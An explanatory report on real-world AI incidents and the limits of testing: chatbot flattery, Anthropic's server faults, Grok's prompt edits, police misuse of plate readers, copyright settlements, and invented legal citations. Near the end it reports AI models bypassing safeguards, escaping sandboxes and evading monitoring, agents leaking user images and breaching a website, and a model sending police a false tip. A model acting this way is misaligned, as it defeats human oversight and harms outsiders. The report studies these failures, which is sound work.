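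The lawsuits' influence on the tests for users in distress is harder to judge. OpenAI was testing answers about suicide before the Raine family sued. It had also promised, in its post-mortem on the flattering update, to make personal advice a more important part of its safety work.

A basic flattery test is simple to design. A tester could ask a model to judge several hundred business plans twice each, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model is consistently kinder when the plan is presented as the user's, it is probably flattering the user. The tester can then run the same test on the previous version of the model and compare the results.

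Emotional reliance is harder to test because it develops slowly. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, testers can see whether the model encourages a user to return to it instead of talking to friends or family. But a simulated user cannot become lonely or lose sleep, so these tests measure the model's behavior and not its effect on a person.

Researchers can also build tests from incident records, as Kong did for child safety. Kong compiled a list of hazards from the guidelines of three expert organisations, then searched the AIID and the AIAAIC for incidents that the list did not cover. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted categories that the experts had already described, so, like the flattery at OpenAI, they involved known hazards.

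Kong then used 13 incidents in education to build a test. A language model wrote five harmful requests based on each incident, and the test also included 65 harmless requests. Three versions of Llama Guard, a filter that checks prompts for safety, detected only 48–51% of the harmful ones. But more than half of the harmful requests concerned cheating at school, which is much less obviously dangerous than the requests in most safety benchmarks. The test also did not cover mental health and relationships, although Kong's list of hazards includes them. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well such filters would protect a child in distress.

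### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's problem in 2025 came from the systems that ran its models. In early August, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic attributed the decline to three overlapping faults and said it never reduces quality to cope with demand.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers can use it through Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Two people who ask the same model the same question may therefore be using different hardware and software.

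| Fault | Start | Models affected | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Began deploying a fix on September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed the change on September 2 |
| Errors in choosing the next token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12 |

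The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let Claude handle up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A user sent to a wrong server was likely to stay on it for later messages, so some people were affected much more than the average user. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

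The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that used Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious errors.

The third fault came from an attempt to repair an older one:

1. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random from the likelier ones. On Google's chips, parts of this calculation used different levels of numerical precision. They could therefore disagree about which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared from the choice.
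2. Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to correct the difference in precision. They believed that this solved the underlying problem, so they removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only under certain conditions. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

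Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

All three faults were operational failures. The post-mortem reports worse answers but no specific injury or financial loss, so it is unclear whether the faults led to an incident in the sense used here. They still reveal a weakness that could affect any evaluation.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

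Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also try the changes themselves and release them to small groups first. These checks did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still reach the right conclusion after a stray token early in an answer.

Anthropic also relied too heavily on evaluations whose results varied by chance. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and a model normally answers 80% correctly. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, only eight are affected, and the score falls by at most 0.8 points, which a tester could easily mistake for normal variation. At the 16% peak, 160 questions would be affected and the drop might be obvious, but only if the tester ran the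 evaluation on the live service at that time.

Adding more questions would not have helped a test catch the first fault if it ran on a separate, correctly configured server, because the fault depended on how the live servers shared requests. The score could have been accurate for the system that Anthropic tested but wrong for the one that some customers were using. A safety evaluation could mislead in the same way if a developer measured a model's refusals carefully, then ran the model with a fault that changed them. Anthropic did not report whether these faults affected refusals.

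Users noticed the decline first, as they had with ChatGPT's flattery, but their reports were hard to interpret because the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms and many people saw no change. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change to its servers. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

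Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its systems from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters in Claude's output. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where they could detect a routing fault like the one in August.

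## Insiders: Grok's altered instructions and police misuse of licence-plate data

Anthropic's server faults were accidents, but people with authorised access can also misuse an AI system or change it without approval. In May 2025, an edit that xAI called unauthorised made its chatbot Grok lecture users about South African politics. A test run after the edit could have exposed the change. In the United States, police officers have used licence-plate cameras to track wives, girlfriends and former partners. Testing the cameras' software would not have stopped this misuse, which depended on who could search the records and whether anyone checked their searches.

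### How a system prompt changes a tested model

Grok replies on X when a user tags its account. Wiggers (2025) explains in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* that these replies depend partly on Grok's system prompt. Software puts these instructions in front of the user's question, and the model answers based on both. A few new sentences in the system prompt can therefore change every answer within minutes, without any change to the model.

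Suppose a supermarket tests a recipe chatbot and finds its advice sound. An employee then adds a line to its prompt telling it to recommend the shop's own sauce with every dish. The test results are still accurate for the model with its old prompt, but customers are now using it with the new one.

Quick edits are also useful in an emergency, as when OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's flattery overnight.

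### Grok's remarks about South Africa

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok about a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then discussed attacks on white farmers. The behavior lasted a few hours.

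xAI traced it to an edit of the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. It said the edit told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy. Someone had got around xAI's code review for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could comment on each change, as IT-Online reported.

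xAI attributed the edit to an employee, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025), but did not disclose who it was. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a manager knew about the change.

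The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. If both explanations are right, xAI had three months' warning that staff could alter Grok without approval, which would make the May incident an organisational failure as well as an insider one.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks on X. xAI again blamed a change to its instructions, but this time the change came through other software:

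| | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start (Pacific time) | May 14, about 3:15 a.m. | July 7, about 11 p.m. |
| Duration | A few hours | 16 hours |
| Cause, according to xAI | Unauthorised edit to the prompt | Code update that brought back old instructions |
| Main remedies | More checks on edits, published prompts | Old code removed, system restructured, new prompt published |

The old instructions made Grok susceptible to the content of other users' posts, including extremist ones, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI also said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported.

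xAI did not call the July update unauthorised. On its account, the July episode was an operational failure, in which a routine change had an effect that nobody intended. Who approved the update, and whether anyone tested it first, remains unclear.

The model's part in the episode is also disputed. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*. Musk wrote in a post the same day, July 12, that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The post is reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025).

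Both explanations could be partly right. The old instructions may have triggered the posts, and the model's training may have made it unusually easy to prompt into writing them. xAI could test this by giving several models the same instructions and threads and comparing their answers.

### What a test of Grok could have caught

Neither the EU code nor any of the three developers' frameworks discussed earlier lists hateful posts as a separate hazard. Developers test for bias and for compliance with harmful requests, so the hazard counts as tested on the broad reading. But asking a chatbot for hateful material in a test would not reproduce the May episode, in which people asked about baseball.

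A better test for that case is to run a fixed set of ordinary questions through the chatbot automatically after every change to the prompt. If an edit makes the chatbot insert a political topic into one answer in 20, the chance of seeing the topic at least once in 100 answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Since the questions aren't about politics, even one such answer would be a reason to look at the edit.

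The July fault would have been harder to find. Grok was reacting to what other users had written, so it might have answered single questions normally. Testers would have needed to give it whole threads, including some with hateful posts.

An employee who can avoid code review can probably avoid a test that runs as part of it. xAI could guard against this by testing the live chatbot continuously and sending the results to people who cannot edit the prompt. Publishing the prompts, as xAI promised to do in May, is a weaker protection, because the harmful instructions in July came in through other code.

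### The Costa Mesa case

In the police cases, nobody altered the AI system. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns Robert Josett, a former officer in Costa Mesa, California, who used licence-plate readers made by Flock Safety.

Flock's cameras photograph passing cars, and image-recognition software reads the plates. An officer doesn't need a warrant to type in a plate number and see where and when the cameras recorded that car. Flock has more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026).

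Prosecutors accused Josett of using the system to find a woman he was having an affair with, along with her other romantic interests, so that he could follow them. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to unauthorised computer access and fraud, repeated harassing calls and contempt of court (New Santa Ana, 2026). The court sentenced him to three years of probation and a domestic violence programme.

He also made 13 improper searches in a separate state police database, and he could have harassed the woman by phone without the cameras. But finding her car would have taken much more work without them, so the AI system contributed to the stalking.

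The police department put Josett on leave in December 2023. According to prosecutors, he was still using the plate readers in June 2024, when he looked for the address of the woman's new boyfriend. The misuse was an insider failure, and leaving his access open for six months was an operational one.

The system did what Flock had designed it to do. Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa Ditch License Plate Surveillance Cameras After Cop Stalking Scandal* (2026) reports Flock's claim that its cameras read plates correctly 93% of the time. An accuracy test could check that figure, but a more accurate reader would have made Josett's searches more effective. The frameworks do not name this hazard, and no test in the developers' system cards measures it.

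### How many similar searches are known

The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 cases, the targets were partners, former partners, their new partners or women the officers wanted to meet. Of the 50 cases, 46 involved Flock's system.

The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, keeps a longer list. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that the list held more than 140 cases when it opened on August 12, 2026, and 170 two weeks later. By December, the list itself, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026), showed 279. That total includes camera errors, to which accuracy tests are relevant. In Kentucky, for example, armed police came to an innocent couple's home after a camera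 misidentified their truck as one involved in a road rage incident.

The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) has a separate list of about 90 entries. Many are allegations that no court has ruled on.

The rapid growth of these lists doesn't show that misuse is increasing. Many cases added in late 2026 concern searches from earlier years, and several came to light because reporters noticed odd patterns in search logs and contacted the police. Flock says offenders are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 cases in the Post's count would be about one user in 3,000, but the count includes only people who were caught.

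### Why search logs did not stop the misuse

Flock records searches, so evidence of the stalking was often available while it was happening. A police chief in Georgia looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Any of his staff who had reviewed the log would have had to report their own boss. The former girlfriend discovered the extent of the searches on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects public search logs.

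Logs are also less useful when officers give vague or false reasons or use someone else's login. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for almost a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed, according to the Institute for Justice. In Indianapolis, an officer allegedly used a colleague's login to look up his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so the log would have listed the colleague.

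The California State Auditor had already examined four agencies that used plate readers, including the Los Angeles police, and told them to expand their oversight of users.

Public access to the logs has exposed some cases that departments missed. The OECD's incidents monitor lists one of them as *Milwaukee Police Officer Misuses AI License Plate System for Personal Surveillance* (2026). The officer's targets found his searches by entering their plate numbers on the website Have I Been Flocked. Flock has since removed names and plates from the logs that agencies share across its network, according to the site's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*. Publishing every plate would carry its own privacy risks, but victims can no longer find searches for their plates in those logs.

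### Checks that fit insider failures

The most useful checks control changes and access, and each would have helped in only some of these cases:

| Check | Grok, May | Grok, July | Costa Mesa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person must approve changes or searches | Yes, if nobody can bypass it | Only if the reviewer spots the old instructions | Probably |
| Access ends when an employee goes on leave | No | No | Yes, for the 2024 searches |
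| Automatic review of logs | Could flag an unapproved edit | Little help | Yes, if it flags repeated searches |
| Re-testing after a change | Yes | Yes, with whole threads | No |

Several of these checks take little effort. Closing an absent officer's account takes minutes, yet the Institute for Justice lists an officer in Akron, Ohio, who also kept searching while on leave. In April 2026, Flock introduced an optional tool that scans for repeated searches of one vehicle and searches by off-duty officers. It could have flagged the Georgia chief within weeks if the warning had gone to someone outside his department.

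Police departments could also test their own supervision. An auditor with a trial account could search for her own car 50 times in one night without giving a case number, and measure how long it takes for anyone to question the searches. This would recreate the circumstances of many of these incidents, but it would test the department rather than the AI.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that some misuse is inevitable and that the company's job is to make sure offenders face consequences. Offenders face consequences only if someone detects the misuse and a law punishes it. Idaho's attorney general did not prosecute a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, partly because misuse of plate readers is not a separate crime there.

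Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, argues in the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) that abuse will continue unless police need a warrant for each search. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who advises agencies and technology companies, warns that strict limits could discourage police from using the cameras at all. A warrant rule would address the problem of chiefs supervising themselves, because a judge would decide whether to allow each search. It would also slow the search for a kidnapped child, so it would need an exception for emergencies.

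### Insiders in the frameworks

AI developers address insider threats in their frameworks and risk reports, which include measures against employees who might steal a model's weights.

Those defences are designed to keep copies of the model from leaving the company, but the person who edited Grok's prompt only needed a way to change the text that the live chatbot received. The reviews of code changes that Anthropic describes in its risk report are closer to what xAI needed, provided they cover prompts and staff cannot skip them.

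Developers have good reason to worry most about theft, because a company cannot recall stolen weights and a thief could permanently remove the model's safeguards. By contrast, xAI reversed the May edit to Grok's instructions within hours. But defences against theft do not apply to the police officers, who worked for Flock's customers and were allowed to use the system.

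## Legal harms: training data, chatbot promises and invented citations

Three kinds of legal breach by developers and users of AI are well documented. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger the wrong refund rule, and lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that an AI tool made up. Developers test models for invented facts, which is relevant to the citations and perhaps to the chatbot. A model test would not have prevented the harm to the books' authors, because Anthropic broke the law when it acquired the books.

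### How Anthropic acquired its books

In August 2024, the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their work. Judge William Alsup set out the facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic. |
| January or February 2021 | Co-founder Ben Mann downloads Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. |
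| June 2021 | Mann downloads at least five million pirated copies from Library Genesis. |
| July 2022 | Anthropic downloads at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. |
| March 2023 | Anthropic releases the first version of Claude. |

Anthropic could have bought the books, but it downloaded them from pirate sites to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Legal concerns later made it less keen to train on pirated books, but it kept the copies.

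In 2024, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He asked major publishers about licences, then let the talks lapse. His team bought millions of print books instead, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic stored the scans with the pirated files in a central library and planned to keep them all forever, even books it never used to train a model.

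### What the judge allowed

US law permits some copying without the owner's permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors, including whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, and treated three uses separately:

| Use | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying books to train Claude | Fair | The purpose was "exceedingly transformative" |
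| Scanning print books that Anthropic had bought | Fair | Each scan replaced a paper copy, and Anthropic did not distribute it |
| Keeping pirated books in a permanent library | Not fair | Building a general-purpose library did not excuse the piracy |

Anthropic had no right to its pirated library, whether or not Claude would have passed the obvious copyright test, which is to give a model the opening of a book and see whether it continues word for word. Alsup assumed, as the authors argued, that the trained models had memorised books almost word for word. But Anthropic's software filtered what Claude showed to users, and the authors did not allege that anyone had received an infringing copy.

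Mann made the first download within two months of the company's founding, and all three downloads came before the public could use Claude. Anyone who checked where the files came from could have found the problem, and Anthropic's staff already knew, so the legal failure was also an organisational one. The EU code calls for developers to have a copyright policy, which suits this hazard better than a benchmark would.

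### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic and the authors agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial over the pirated copies. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works before fees and costs. The amount per work is four times the usual legal minimum of $750.

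Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies. Some were duplicates, but the settlement also excludes many other books. It covers a book only if the book had a standard identification number and its copyright owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Authors of unregistered books get nothing, although Anthropic copied their work in the same way, so the size of the payment is a poor measure of how many people the copying affected.

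Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026, but some may wait a long time for their money. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports three appeals in August, two by law firms over fees and one by an author whose objections included the exclusion of unregistered books. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued Anthropic separately.

Those who stayed in the settlement gave up only claims about how Anthropic obtained and copied their books before August 25, 2025, and can still sue over what Claude writes.

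### Other training cases in late 2026

The settlement ended the case without setting a precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* pointed out. As of November 5, 2026, US courts had still not decided whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, decided that Meta's training of its Llama models on thirteen authors' books was also fair use. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that the authors had produced no evidence of harm to the market for their books. Authors with better evidence might therefore win. In June 2026, the thirteen authors asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

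On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built an AI legal search engine. ROSS's contractors had written about 25,000 training memos using thousands of short summaries of points of law from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS had used the summaries for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and to become its direct competitor.

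ROSS's system only found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots. Lawyers expect to test how far it applies in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writers disagree about the ruling, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises it as a disservice to fair use.

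The largest pending dispute began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Times and other publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a fair use ruling in early November 2026. The US government supports OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It argues that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

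If the judge accepts that distinction, model evaluations could become more useful in copyright cases. A tester can ask a chatbot about several hundred recent articles and measure how much of their wording it repeats.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise to a customer concerns a much smaller sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel.

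Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although a representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

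1. Air Canada had a duty to take care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was wrong or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it.
3. Air Canada was negligent. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.
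5. Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just part of the website. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not give him a copy. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

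The decision attracted more attention than its legal weight justified. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it a small step from earlier law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expects many similar disputes. The case also concerned a company that used a chatbot on its own site, whereas the suicide lawsuits against OpenAI concern a developer's responsibility.

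It is unclear whether a model evaluation could have caught the error, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have used answers written by an employee, which a proofreader could have corrected. If a language model produced the answer, developers' tests for invented facts are relevant, but those tests are unlikely to include one airline's refund policy.

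In either case, Air Canada could have asked the chatbot a list of questions about the airline's rules and compared the answers with its web pages. It would have needed to repeat the test whenever a rule or the chatbot changed.

### From a ChatGPT answer to a fine

Invented court citations are a clearer example of a model error. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes the landmark case *Mata v. Avianca*, which began as a personal injury claim against the airline.

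1. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents.
2. They filed a response that cited at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with invented quotations.
3. Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations. The claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those as well.
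4. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He punished them for the original mistake, for failing to check their work, and for defending the invented cases after others had challenged them. When they did look for confirmation, they got it from the tool that had made the error, much as the Arup employee sought reassurance in a call the fraudsters had arranged.

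### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives the first two totals below. The latest total comes from Vaquill's company blog, which also reports that 1,492 of the cases are from the United States.

| Date | Cases | New cases per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
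| June 9, 2025 | 149 | – |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace almost doubled and then held steady at about five cases a day. The problem may have levelled off, or Charlotin may be unable to find and add cases any faster.

Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. The total therefore leaves out many filings with fake citations, including those that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them.

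Charlotin also includes AI-generated arguments other than fake citations. In one of the earliest entries, a Brazilian lawyer submitted a fable he had written with ChatGPT, and the country's electoral court fined him for a baseless intervention.

### What error rates leave unexplained

Many legal research tools now search a library of real cases before they write an answer, which should make them invent less. They still hallucinate at rates of 17–33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures are for products at least a year old, so today's tools may do better. Results from more recent general tests are not clear-cut either. Those for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, were mixed.

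Even an up-to-date error rate would not predict how many bad filings reach a court, because that also depends on whether lawyers check the answers. Suppose a tool gets 2% of its answers wrong, and a lawyer relies on 20 of its answers in a brief without checking them. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Another lawyer uses a tool that is wrong five times as often, but she looks up and reads every case before filing. Almost none of her briefs will contain an invented case, even though her tool would score much worse on a benchmark.

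Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, or how many of these they check, so the 2,184 cases can't be turned into a rate. The number of cases could rise even as models improve, if more people use them or users trust them more.

Checking whether a case exists is usually quick for someone with access to a legal database. One US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library. Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically. Automatic checks are less reliable when a model has misdescribed a real case, because someone still has to read the decision.

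Some people have no lawyer to check citations for them. Of five entries in the database from April to June 2023, three involve people who represented themselves. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or may be unable to afford a legal database to check it. A more accurate model would help them more than it would help lawyers, who already have a duty to check.

### Model failure, user failure or both

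*Mata v. Avianca* required two failures: ChatGPT invented the decisions, and the lawyers filed them unchecked. Three reasonable rules for classifying incidents would give very different results for 100 such cases:

| Rule | Model failures | User failures |
|---|---|---|
| Record every failure that contributed | 100 | 100 |
| Record only where the error first arose | 100 | 0 |
| Record only the last failure before the harm | 0 | 100 |

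Li and colleagues used the first rule for their 499 incidents. Invented citations would look like a problem for developers to address through evaluations under the second rule, and a matter for bar associations and judges under the third. Castel's decision is closest to the third, since he punished the lawyers and their firm, but he was ruling on their conduct and did not need to decide how much responsibility OpenAI shared.

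The first rule is the most informative for deciding what to test, because it shows that either a better model or a more careful lawyer could have prevented the harm. On the three degrees of match, the hazard is not named in the frameworks, but it is tested on the broad reading. An evaluation that prompts a model for precedents and checks whether they exist would nearly reproduce the model's part in the harm, but not the lawyer's.

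### Cases in which nobody proved that AI was used

A court can easily establish that a citation is false, but it may not know where it came from. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call.

In the Australian appeal *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (May 2023), for example, the court found that Nash, who represented himself, had cited authorities that did not exist. It suggested only that he might have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. The database lists the AI tool as "implied".

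A December 2026 column, summarised by Newsroom America, makes a similar complaint about another tracker, the LLM Production Incident Tracker. The tracker lists a Nebraska case, *State v. Smith*, although the lawyer expressly denied using generative AI to write the passage in question and the court did not establish that AI was responsible.

Such entries make it harder to count model failures, because people can also misremember cases or make them up. They matter less to a court that wants to keep false citations out of its records, because a clerk who looks up every case will catch the fake ones regardless of whether a person or a model wrote them.

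## Whether incident counts should decide what is tested

Only about 2% of the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified clearly involved a framework hazard, and even a generous count gives about 9%. Fraud, bias and misinformation were all much more common. A critic of current testing could build an argument on such figures:

1. Incident records show where the harm from AI comes from.
2. Past harm is a good guide to future harm.
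3. Developers should aim their tests at the hazards with the greatest expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.
4. Developers therefore test for the wrong things when they concentrate on weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control.

The argument is a good reason to add tests for common harms, but a poor reason to drop tests for rare and severe ones. Incident records are too incomplete to rank hazards reliably, and the risk of an AI catastrophe could be surprisingly high even though none has happened in four years. Model tests also can't detect some of the most common harms.

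### Events missing from the databases

An event usually enters a public database only if a journalist writes about it. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents, and that people submit only some of those to the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues say that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. For example, journalists are unlikely to report on a chatbot that makes thousands of users slightly lonelier.

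Other events stay inside companies. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to unnamed sources, AI models had bypassed safeguards, escaped sandboxes or tried to avoid monitoring. The Agent Incident Registry, published the same month, had 487 records.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. The larger one includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave, and most of the events are not known to have caused harm. Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a large total. In one set of experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, on a task that was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce more than 10,000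 attempts.

Some of the events that became public that month did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

Even developers may learn of an incident late, so a count can miss incidents that have already happened. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, an Anthropic model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October.

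Companies also have a legal reason to avoid recording such events. McGregor explains that people who sue a company may be able to obtain its internal records of harm. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports but don't call them incidents.

Aviation shows that much fuller records are possible. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. By contrast, most of the top contributors to the AIID come from civil society, and AI companies have little involvement.

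A defender of the argument could reply that an incomplete record is still evidence, which is true when the question is whether a hazard exists. One deleted database proves that an agent can delete a database. Mengesha and colleagues also treat the recorded number of incidents as a minimum for the real number.

Ranking hazards by their share of the incidents in a database is accurate only if the missing incidents resemble the recorded ones, and there is little reason to expect that. A fraud victim can go to the police or the press, but when an agent misbehaves inside a laboratory, there is no such victim, and the people who know about it work for the developer.

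### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a rising incident count can have three explanations. Journalists may be paying more attention, people may be using AI more, or each use may have become more dangerous. Only the last means that the systems are getting worse.

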